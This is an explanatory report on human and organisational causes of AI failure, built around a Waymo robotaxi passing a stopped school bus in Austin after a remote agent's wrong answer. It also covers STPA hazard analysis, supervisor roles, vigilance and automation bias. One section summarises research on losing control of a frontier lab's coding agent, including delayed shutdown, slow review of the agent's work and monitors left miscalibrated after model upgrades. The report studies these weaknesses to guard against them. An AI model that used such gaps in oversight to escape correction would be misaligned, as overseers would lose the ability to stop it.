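# Human and organisational causes of AI system failure

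## The people, procedures and organisation around an AI system

A deployed AI system depends on the people who advise or supervise it, the instructions they follow, and the company, agency or armed force that employs them. Some recoveries begin with these people, instructions or organisations, as do some failures that at first look like software faults.

A case from Austin, Texas, involves people, procedures and organisation. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came upon a school bus that had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop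 arms were out, so Texas law required other traffic to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance desk: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

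The video evidence leaves little doubt about that sequence, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not determined a probable cause. In its account, the NTSB does not say what the agent could see on the screen or why the agent answered "No". Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which would mean 2027 or early 2028. It had not appeared by mid-November 2026.

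### The answer, the question and the desk

The simplest explanation of the Austin case is that an *operator* made a mistake. An operator is a person who supervises, advises, approves or corrects an AI system while it runs. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests, and the driving software can use or reject their answers. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that telling a car the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, whatever Waymo calls the job. The Austin case fits Koopman's description better, because the car stood still until a person answered, then moved.

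Seven self-driving car companies assured a US senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt them. The doubt seems fair. The senator's staff also ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images, but these seem less likely to explain the failure. The agent was in Michigan, but the licence problem the staff identified concerns Waymo's workers in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its US centres at 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car went past.

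A *standard operating procedure* (SOP) is a written instruction for how to do a recurring task and what to do when it goes wrong. Waymo had decided in advance that the car would ask for help in this situation and how the question would be worded. The question combines two, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could apply to either. A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the taxi past children who are boarding instead of keeping it waiting for a minute. An SOP could allow for this by requiring a second look before a "No" takes effect, or by giving the agent a way to report an unclear picture. Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo's does, because the company declined to share its SOPs on grounds of confidentiality in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Waymo does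 say in the letter that agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live, so the Novi agent had presumably trained on this one.

The *production organisation* consists of the teams, managers and contractors who build, test, change, run and monitor the system. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. This ratio is less of a concern because agents deal only with requests, each exchange lasts seconds, and the software resolves most of its questions before a person has answered. How Waymo manages its agents may be more informative than the ratio. It scores them on correctness and handling time, withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and requires remedial training before that agent returns to live work. Scoring handling time could plausibly encourage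 hasty answers, though nothing published so far shows that it did so on 12 January.

Two months earlier, the desk had passed an outside audit. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its training and practices, spent several days on site, and found that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice document for remote assistance. This is evidence that Waymo ran the desk as the industry recommends. It does not show whether those recommendations are good enough for encounters with school buses, and there are no federal standards for remote assistance to compare them with.

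Waymo had also decided to keep its cars on the road while school buses were running. The Austin school district asked it in November 2025 to take them off during those hours. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked Waymo by email whether it had done so or planned to. The company refused the district's request, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Had it agreed, no Waymo car would have been on East Oltorf Street at that hour.

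### Reliable parts, unsafe system

Waymo had already repaired one school-bus defect by January, and the history of that defect shows why a model's accuracy is not enough to establish that the whole system is safe. Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a safety defect.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the rule against obstructing buses made the car drive forward. The rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Both the rule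 and the new prediction method had a sensible purpose, and each might well have passed a test on its own.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger arises from how the components, including people, interact. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories.) Reliability, meaning how consistently a component meets its specification, is therefore different from safety, which is a property of the whole system in the place where it runs. A high benchmark score is never enough to show that a system is safe, though some purposes require one.

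Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number were 5,000 and the system handled 99.9% of them correctly, it would still mishandle five a week. The percentage also doesn't show whether a child was in the road at the time.

Results from one setting may also not hold in another. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings gave the example of Cruise, a robotaxi firm that expanded in San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. David Bates of Harvard raised the concern at the same event that people may oversee an AI system less closely as it becomes more accurate. If he is right, weaker oversight can offset some of the benefit of a better model.

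Cars in a fleet can also interfere with each other. When a power failure left traffic signals dark in December 2025, Waymo's cars, which can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first. That is prudent for a single car, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that requests can exceed the remote agents' capacity and that delays can then spiral. It also notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. A method that treats each car as independent may have trouble untangling the blocked cars.

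Waymo's overall record still matters. The company reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, it had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A fleet with that record can still have a bad problem with school buses, especially if a new release introduced the problem, since most of those miles were driven on older software. Waymo's chief safety officer called its performance around school buses superior to that of human drivers, while Koopman put it at perhaps ten times worse on a rough calculation. Neither published the underlying rates, so it is hard to say who is right.

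### Hazards, near misses and older weaknesses

Safety engineers separate harm from the conditions that make it possible. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. For example, a car moving past a bus while children board is a hazard, and the loss would be a child being struck. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Near misses like this give an organisation evidence about a hazard without anyone being hurt, provided that it does not treat the absence of injuries as proof that the risk was small.

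An *active failure* is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, with immediate effect. The "No" from the agent in Novi looks like one. It would be a less clear example if the images on the agent's screen did not show the flashing lights, because the answer would then have been reasonable given what the agent saw. A *latent condition* is a weakness created earlier by design, management or procedure that does no harm until something triggers it. Waymo's rule against obstructing buses was a latent condition that the August release triggered. The obvious candidates for latent conditions on 12 January are the two-part question and a design that let one person's answer release the car, though the NTSB has endorsed neither.

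The distinction has a practical use, because repairing one cause leaves the others where they were. Waymo's remedy, which it finished installing on 17 November 2025, stopped the software from ranking "get out of the bus's way" above "stay still". On 12 January the car did stay still. It moved because of what a person told it, and the remedy as Waymo described it does not address that route. (The same release included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which the recall report does not itemise.)

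Later events suggest that the recall did not fix everything. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a school-bus incident of 25 March 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established the causes, so nobody can yet say how many of the later incidents involved the remote desk.

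### People as a source of recovery

People also notice and correct problems that the designers did not foresee, as examples from the same company show. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that people are the weak part of the system and that having fewer of them would make it safer.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in a traffic lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police (NTSB).

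The first school-bus event that Waymo traced to the 2025 defect, on 22 September, drew no police citation, but the company's own monitoring found it. In October its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in such events, and on 30 October an internal body, the Field Safety Committee, ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The recovery was not quick. Eight weeks passed between the first event and the last updated car, and police issued 12 citations in that time. A later recall report from NHTSA (2026) records that the same committee restricted freeway driving in 2026 after trouble around construction zones, and that Waymo resumed freeway trips only once it had begun installing new software. Waymo could therefore take cars off a type of road while it looked for a cause, but it chose not to do the equivalent for Austin's school runs.

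Some of the correction came from outside. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arms. Koopman thinks this is the main reason most of the reports come from Austin, and other cities may not be checking for these violations.

Agents' successes are much harder to count than their failures. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, but it and the other six companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their agents step in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the wrong answer of 12 January was one error in a hundred such questions or one in a million, and those two error rates would need very different remedies.

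### Origins of the subject and the order of the work

The study of human and organisational causes of failure grew out of accidents that broken equipment could not fully explain. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, and the operators, misled about the valve by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed. After the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, attention widened from the control room to the managers and institutions behind it. Aviation contributed checklists, many written after fatal crashes, and more recently showed the danger of trusting a part because it worked elsewhere. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker, but it worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots were not told about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.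 The same researchers add that the dangers behind such disasters were usually well known to somebody beforehand, which is the best reason to think looking for them is worthwhile.

The work of running or assessing an AI system has a natural order. The first step is to map who gives commands to whom and what information comes back, which engineers call a control structure. The second is to design supervising roles that people can actually perform, allowing for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. The next steps are to estimate how often a human check will fail, write procedures, and control changes to the system. Somebody must also be able to raise the alarm and stop the system, and whether anybody will do so depends heavily on safety culture, the shared habits that decide how an organisation treats risk in practice. After a failure,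 investigators have to look beyond the last person who acted, and what they learn depends partly on who they are and how they handle blame. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and anyone who relies on them needs to know where it is weak.

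## Mapping who controls the system and how control can fail

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before an accident exposes them, is the best-developed way to map a control structure and look for weaknesses in it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has been developing it since 2004, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains its four steps. An analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could cause a hazard, and writes scenarios that explain how somebody could come to give such a command. The analyst draws people, software and whole departments in the same diagram under the same rules, which suits failures like the one in Austin, where a car, a remote worker and a company's procedures all played a part.

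### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a system do not keep it within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a sensible command given at the wrong moment. Many older methods instead treat an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until it bursts, so preventing it means breaking a link in the chain.

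The basic unit is a control loop, in which a *controller* (which may be a person, a program or a department) gives commands to something and receives feedback from it. The controller has a *process model*, meaning its belief about the current state of what it controls, and a rule for choosing commands based on that belief. For a person, the rule may be a written procedure or a habit. If the belief is wrong, a controller can follow the rule perfectly and still give a disastrous command.

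Leveson and Thomas use the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as its legs touched the ground. The leg sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. No sensor had failed, and the software met its requirements. The fault was in the software's process model, which wrongly represented the spacecraft as already on the ground.

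People's beliefs can go wrong for similar reasons. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The better repair was to add the missing movement, because retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have addressed the cause. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that people who run a system act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. This assumption will sometimes be false, but it directs attention to the information, which an organisation can change.

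### A worked example: the remote-assistance desk

A hypothetical company runs 400 driverless cars in one city. When the driving software is unsure, it sends a question to a remote worker, who can reply "proceed" or "stay stopped". A shift supervisor oversees the remote workers, a software team writes the driving software and the questions, company management sets budgets and targets, and a regulator issues the permit.

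The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. Three will do here: death or injury (L1), stranded passengers or traffic (L2), and withdrawal of the permit (L3). Three hazards could lead to these losses if conditions outside the system are bad enough:

- H1: A car moves into space that a person occupies or is about to enter (L1, L3).
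- H2: A car stands where it blocks traffic or emergency vehicles (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: Cars run in conditions that the company has not shown they can handle (L1, L2, L3).

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list at most about seven to ten hazards, and to leave out individual components and the word "unsafe". "The remote worker is distracted" therefore does not belong on the list. It is a possible cause of H1, and listing it this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: a car must not move into space that a person occupies or is about to enter. If that constraint is violated, a second one requires the car to detect the person and stop.

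The next step is to diagram the control structure, with the highest authority at the top, commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. A downward arrow means only that a controller can give the command. The command may still arrive late, or the recipient may ignore it.

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | To management: permit conditions, suspension of the permit | Crash reports, yearly mileage |
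| Company management | To the supervisor: staffing, target for handling time. To the software team: release dates | Monthly costs, average handling time, crash reports |
| Software team | To the cars: new software, including the questions they send | Driving logs |
| Shift supervisor | To the workers: assignments and breaks. To the cars: closure of an area to the fleet | Length of the queue, handling times, workers' complaints |
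| Remote worker | To a car: "proceed" or "stay stopped" | The car's question, camera images |
| Driving software | To the car's motor, brakes and steering | Cameras and other sensors |

Two gaps are obvious. Workers can complain to the supervisor about a badly worded question, but the complaint can't reach the software team that wrote the question. Management knows how fast the desk answers, but unless there is a crash, it doesn't know how often the answers are wrong.

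The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Few commands are unsafe in every context, so the analyst considers four ways each one could be unsafe: the controller does not give it when it is needed; gives it when it would cause harm; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The last applies only to commands that continue for a time, such as closing an area. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command falls into at least one of them, though an analyst can still fail to think of it.

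| | Controller | Command | Problem | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Remote worker | "Proceed" | Given | People are crossing in front of the car | H1 |
| U2 | Remote worker | "Proceed" | Too late | The scene has changed since the camera took the image | H1 |
| U3 | Remote worker | "Proceed" | Not given | The car is blocking a fire station and the road ahead is clear | H2 |
| U4 | Shift supervisor | Closure of an area | Stopped too soon | Floodwater is still on the road | H3 |
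| U5 | Software team | New release | Too early | Workers have not yet trained on its new questions | H1 |
| U6 | Management | Increase in staffing | Not given | The fleet has grown and requests are waiting | H2 |
| U7 | Management | Target for handling time | Applied too long | New questions take longer to answer correctly | H1 |
| U8 | Regulator | Suspension of the permit | Not given | Reports show the same dangerous behaviour recurring | H1 |

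The context must describe the actual conditions on the street, not what the controller believes about them. "The worker sends 'proceed' in the mistaken belief that the crossing is empty" mixes an unsafe command with one of its causes, and the analyst identifies causes later. The analyst also keeps U1 in the table even if the driving software would normally brake for a pedestrian, because that safeguard may fail.

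Reversing these entries gives requirements, although some need more thought than others:

- **From U2:** The worker must not send "proceed" in response to an outdated image. A worker can't judge an image's age by looking at it, so the requirement has to fall on the software. The car must reject any "proceed" that refers to an image older than a set number of seconds, and send a new image.
- **From U6:** Management must not add cars to the fleet unless the desk can answer requests within a set time during the busiest hour of the week.
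- **From U7:** Management must suspend the handling-time target whenever the software team changes a question, until the supervisor has measured how long correct answers take.

Testing would have to supply the missing numbers.

The last step is to explain how the unsafe commands could occur. In U1, a worker sends "proceed" while people are crossing. The worker may believe the crossing is empty because a parked van hides the people from the camera, or because the image has frozen and the screen gives no sign of it. Or the worker may see the people but send "proceed" because the question is "Is a vehicle blocking the lane?" and the procedure is to answer only that question. The analyst also needs scenarios in which the right command is sent but not carried out. For example, the worker sends "stay stopped", the connection drops, and the driving software treats ten seconds of silence as permission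 to go.

Managers' commands need the same analysis. In U7, management keeps the old target because it believes that the questions are as easy as they were last year, and its monthly report contains nothing to correct that belief. In a full scenario, the software team might release a harder question, management keeps the target, and a worker trying to meet it misses a child at the edge of the picture. Nothing has broken, and everyone has tried to do what the company asked. Regularly reporting the number of wrong answers to both management and the software team would be a better remedy than retraining the worker, which would leave the pressure in place. Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing such scenarios with a list of single factors, such as "frozen image" or "loss of power", because a list makes it easy to miss how the factors combine.

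### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts by listing what each component or step should do and how it could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. At the invented desk, a dropped camera link might score 6 × 5 × 2 = 60, while a frozen image that looks live might score 9 × 2 × 9 = 162. The ranking helps here because the team might otherwise neglect the frozen image, which is rarer. But the handling-time target would probably never get a score, since no part of the system fails when management sets it.

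Fault tree analysis starts with one bad outcome and works backwards. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for work on the Minuteman missile. The analyst identifies what could cause the outcome, links the causes with AND or OR, and breaks them down until only basic events remain. The finished tree shows the *minimum cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that would produce the outcome. For a car that drives into a pedestrian, one such set might be that the driving software fails to detect the pedestrian AND the worker sends "proceed".

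Engineers can also calculate how likely the outcome is if they have good data on the basic events. The simplest calculation assumes that the events are independent, but a single condition, such as low sun in the camera, could cause both the software and the worker to fail. Kroll and colleagues describe another mistake, in which organisations multiply several small probabilities, get a tiny one and then ignore the risk.

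Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and has cost much less. They are not neutral, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a more modest result from the University of Stuttgart. In that experiment, 21 students wrote safety requirements for the software in a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They were split into three groups of seven, and each group worked on each system once, using a different method each time. The first three rows of the table below give the results.

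| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Mean time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Best at finding | Harmful commands, missing feedback, conflicts between controllers | Ways that a part or step can fail | Combinations of events behind a known outcome |
| Choose it when | People and software share control, or the design is still changing | The parts are well understood and their reliability matters | One outcome is bad enough to study alone, with good data on its causes |

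STPA produced the most requirements, but it took the students 23% longer than FMEA and yielded only about a tenth more requirements per minute of work. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they seem to measure each method's portion of everything the students reported, not how much of the real danger it uncovered. Results from beginners with two hours for each task may not carry over to professionals.

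*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study at Google that is a better guide to how much work the analysis takes in a company. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google judged that their findings would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done beforehand. If that is right, the work was small relative to its benefit, but Google made the judgement with hindsight.

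An organisation with enough time could combine the methods, using STPA for the whole system, FMEA for its equipment and data links, and a fault tree for the worst outcome. If there is time for only one, STPA is probably the best choice wherever a person can release, stop or overrule the AI, because searching for failed parts is a poor way to find a well-meant but dangerous answer.

### Trials on machine learning and frontier AI

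Early research on using these methods for machine learning collected opinions before anyone had much experience with them. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and introduced them to FMEA and STPA. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods but thought FMEA gave little help with how people and a system interact. They thought STPA handled this better but was less familiar and would need more training and more cooperation between teams.

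One product manager thought that both methods were far from the engineering culture at technology companies, and that incentives would have to change. A research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is roughly what STPA's second step requires. These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, too short for proper feedback on the scenarios.

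Researchers have since produced worked analyses of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that an unstructured search may miss, but this was a demonstration by one author and doesn't show how many causes a good unstructured search would have missed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific reasons why each part of a control loop might fail. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a single, simple loop and do not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, which are now common.

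In the most detailed of these analyses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier laboratory might control an AI agent that writes its code. They chose not to use fault trees, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security function, a software engineer and the agent itself.

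In one unsafe control action in the analysis, the safety function shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because staff recognise the problem but the company's decision procedure takes too long, or because the warning gets stuck in a queue. Testing the model alone would reveal neither cause. Such delays are a practical concern, since OpenAI has reported a 30-minute lag in reviewing the work of its internal coding agents, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

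Even this small map, with seven commands, produced about 250 scenarios. A language model drafted them, and a second instance sorted them into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They did not rank the hazards, because outsiders lack data on frequency and consequences, and they have not confirmed that any occur in practice. A laboratory with its own incident records could do both. It could also follow the standard for the method that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in March 2025.

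Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm even when no control fails. They used it to identify a problem with model upgrades, which change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitors remain calibrated to the old model. An STPA analyst could also find this by treating the monitor's calibration as part of its process model, but might not think to look.

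*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to derive safety requirements for AI agents that use software tools, then enforcing them with information flow control, a security technique that restricts where data can go. Automatic enforcement is attractive for a rule such as "reject old images", but it cannot ensure that management hires enough workers.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and treats the on-call engineer as one of the controllers. The hazards it identifies include model calls that are never logged and reports sent out with unresolved errors. The same problems are worth checking for whenever a language model drafts scenarios.

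### Signs of a poor map

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that two competent analysts may draw different maps of the same system, so there is no single correct map to check against. Some defects are still easy to recognise.

One weakness of such a map is that it can leave out managers. If the map of the invented company ended at the shift supervisor, U6 and U7 could not appear in the table, and every remedy would apply to the desk. The STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues has this weakness because it shows no executives above the safety function. Their separate review of published safety frameworks, company reports and laws covers higher levels. They found four tasks with no named person or team to carry them out, among them incident reporting and the power to pause or restrict a model. They also found a named role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could cut it back.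 The companies may have people in these roles without saying so, but outsiders cannot check.

Missing feedback arrows are another warning sign. Leveson and Thomas suggest writing down what each controller is responsible for, what it must know to do that, and what information would provide that knowledge. For example, a supervisor who has to close flooded streets needs to know where the water is, which the length of the queue doesn't show. Reviewers should look for controllers that give commands without receiving feedback, and for feedback that goes to somebody with no power to act on it. Vague labels such as "status" or "oversight" can hide either problem, because the analyst can use them without specifying what the information is.

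"Human error" may also appear as a cause. In STPA, a person's unsafe command is the thing to explain, so a scenario that ends with "the worker made a mistake" is unfinished. It needs to include what the worker believed or which rule the worker followed, and where that came from. (The same reasoning underlies CAST, a related method for investigating accidents.)

A map can avoid all these defects and still be wrong about daily practice. Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on documents, which describe how a company intends people to work. Somebody inside the company can watch the work itself, and might learn in an hour with the night shift that workers phone the software team directly about bad questions, or that supervisors no longer close flooded streets because the form takes too long.

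## Designing a supervising job that a person can do

A map of control may show a person controlling an AI system even when nobody in that position could do so. A remote worker who can tell a car to stay stopped has real control only if they have time to look, the picture shows enough to judge by, they can recognise the danger, and the company accepts the delay. An organisation has to arrange these conditions before the system goes live, or give the person a different job.

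### The choice of role

A supervisor can approve each action in advance, watch the system and intervene, answer its questions, or review its work afterwards. Many organisations combine these roles, but each requires different things of the supervisor.

| Role | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to check every request properly, even at the busiest hour | What the action will do, with evidence that doesn't come from the system itself | Judging the action unaided | Refusing, without a penalty for the delay |
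| Watching and intervening | Continuous attention, and enough warning to act before harm | A live view in which trouble stands out | Taking over or shutting down, kept in practice | Stopping the system at once, without asking anyone |
| Answering questions | Seconds or minutes per question, starting cold | The context that led to the question | Making sense of an unfamiliar scene quickly | Replying "I can't tell" and keeping the system waiting |
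| Reviewing afterwards | Hours or days, after any harm has happened | Complete logs and the eventual outcomes | Knowing what a good decision would have looked like | Reversing decisions, and changing or withdrawing the system |

A system that needs a person's approval to act will wait if that person does nothing, while a system that a person only watches will carry on, as Uber's test car did in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Requiring approval is therefore safer wherever waiting is safe, but it is also slow and expensive.

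Answering a system's questions takes much less labour, because one person can serve many machines, but it depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. A car that classifies a school bus as a parked lorry with high confidence will not request help. Reviewing decisions afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, so it suits reversible mistakes, such as a wrongly refused refund. It can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single case.

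Jobs with the same title may need people with different skills. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. This takes driving skill and a fast connection, which a worker answering questions may not need. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has a separate, specially trained team in the United States to handle collisions, police and towing.

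### Whether anyone could step in before harm

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, offer four indicators of whether a person could intervene in time:

- **Time delay** is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect. An order of magnitude, such as minutes or hours, is enough.
- **Observability** is how well people can see the relevant internal state of the system, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for one that anybody could understand.
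- **Human attention** is the number of hours a day that an operator spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong or, if nobody monitors it regularly, the time between checks.
- **Correctability** runs from 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial). It is high if somebody can switch the AI off without disruption, or if a backup can take over quickly.

A company can change these values through its design choices. At the invented remote-assistance desk, the car stands still until somebody answers, so the worker can take as long as road conditions allow. If the software team made the car move off after ten seconds unless a worker objected, the allowable delay would shrink to ten seconds. The worker would have the same screen and training, but the job would change from approving the car's moves to intervening to stop them.

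Ten seconds is very little time for a supervisor to answer a question about a street scene. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people in a crisis can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. They draw on industries such as oil and gas, shipping and aviation, and such a question is simpler than a crisis in those industries. But a company that allows ten seconds should have evidence that this is enough.

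The ability to correct a machine is easy to overrate, because stopping it may only replace one hazard with another. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Several robotaxi companies told the senator's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when they cannot reach a remote worker, but this helps only if the car can find a safe place to stop without advice.

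The indicators are a quick first check and need only data that a small company would have. Their main weakness is that the attention measure counts hours. An operator who watches a screen for eight hours a day would score well on it, but experiments going back to the 1940s suggest that much of that time may be of little use.

### Loss of vigilance

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. These parts are mostly watching for faults and taking over when the system fails. People are bad at watching for long periods, and taking over needs skills they no longer practise. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

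Research on how well people keep watch began in wartime, when British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more and more signals the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best length for their shifts. He asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the National Academies.

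People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch. This *vigilance decrement* is among the most widely repeated findings in the field, and in many tasks at least half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. A fast stream of harmless events makes it worse, which is a concern for anyone who reads the logs of a busy AI agent.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, finds that recent work has challenged the first explanation. The cause matters to a manager because a reluctant observer may need an easier way to report doubts, while one who has stopped looking needs a break.

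### Complacency under steady reliability

*Complacency* is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed low or stayed high for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

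After about 20 minutes, people with a routine whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at catching its failures. Some of them had a routine that was consistently poor, so constancy seems to have mattered as well as quality. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The second result suggests that complacency depends on competing work, and that a supervisor who also answers email, trains recruits or watches a second system is at greater risk. However, a half-hour laboratory session is a short test, and a person with nothing else to do for a whole shift will still face the problem Mackworth found.

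### Automation bias

Automation bias can occur when a system gives no warning as well as when it makes a recommendation, because people may take the lack of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. The best-known experiment on automation bias is in a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka and colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the same design and figures. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

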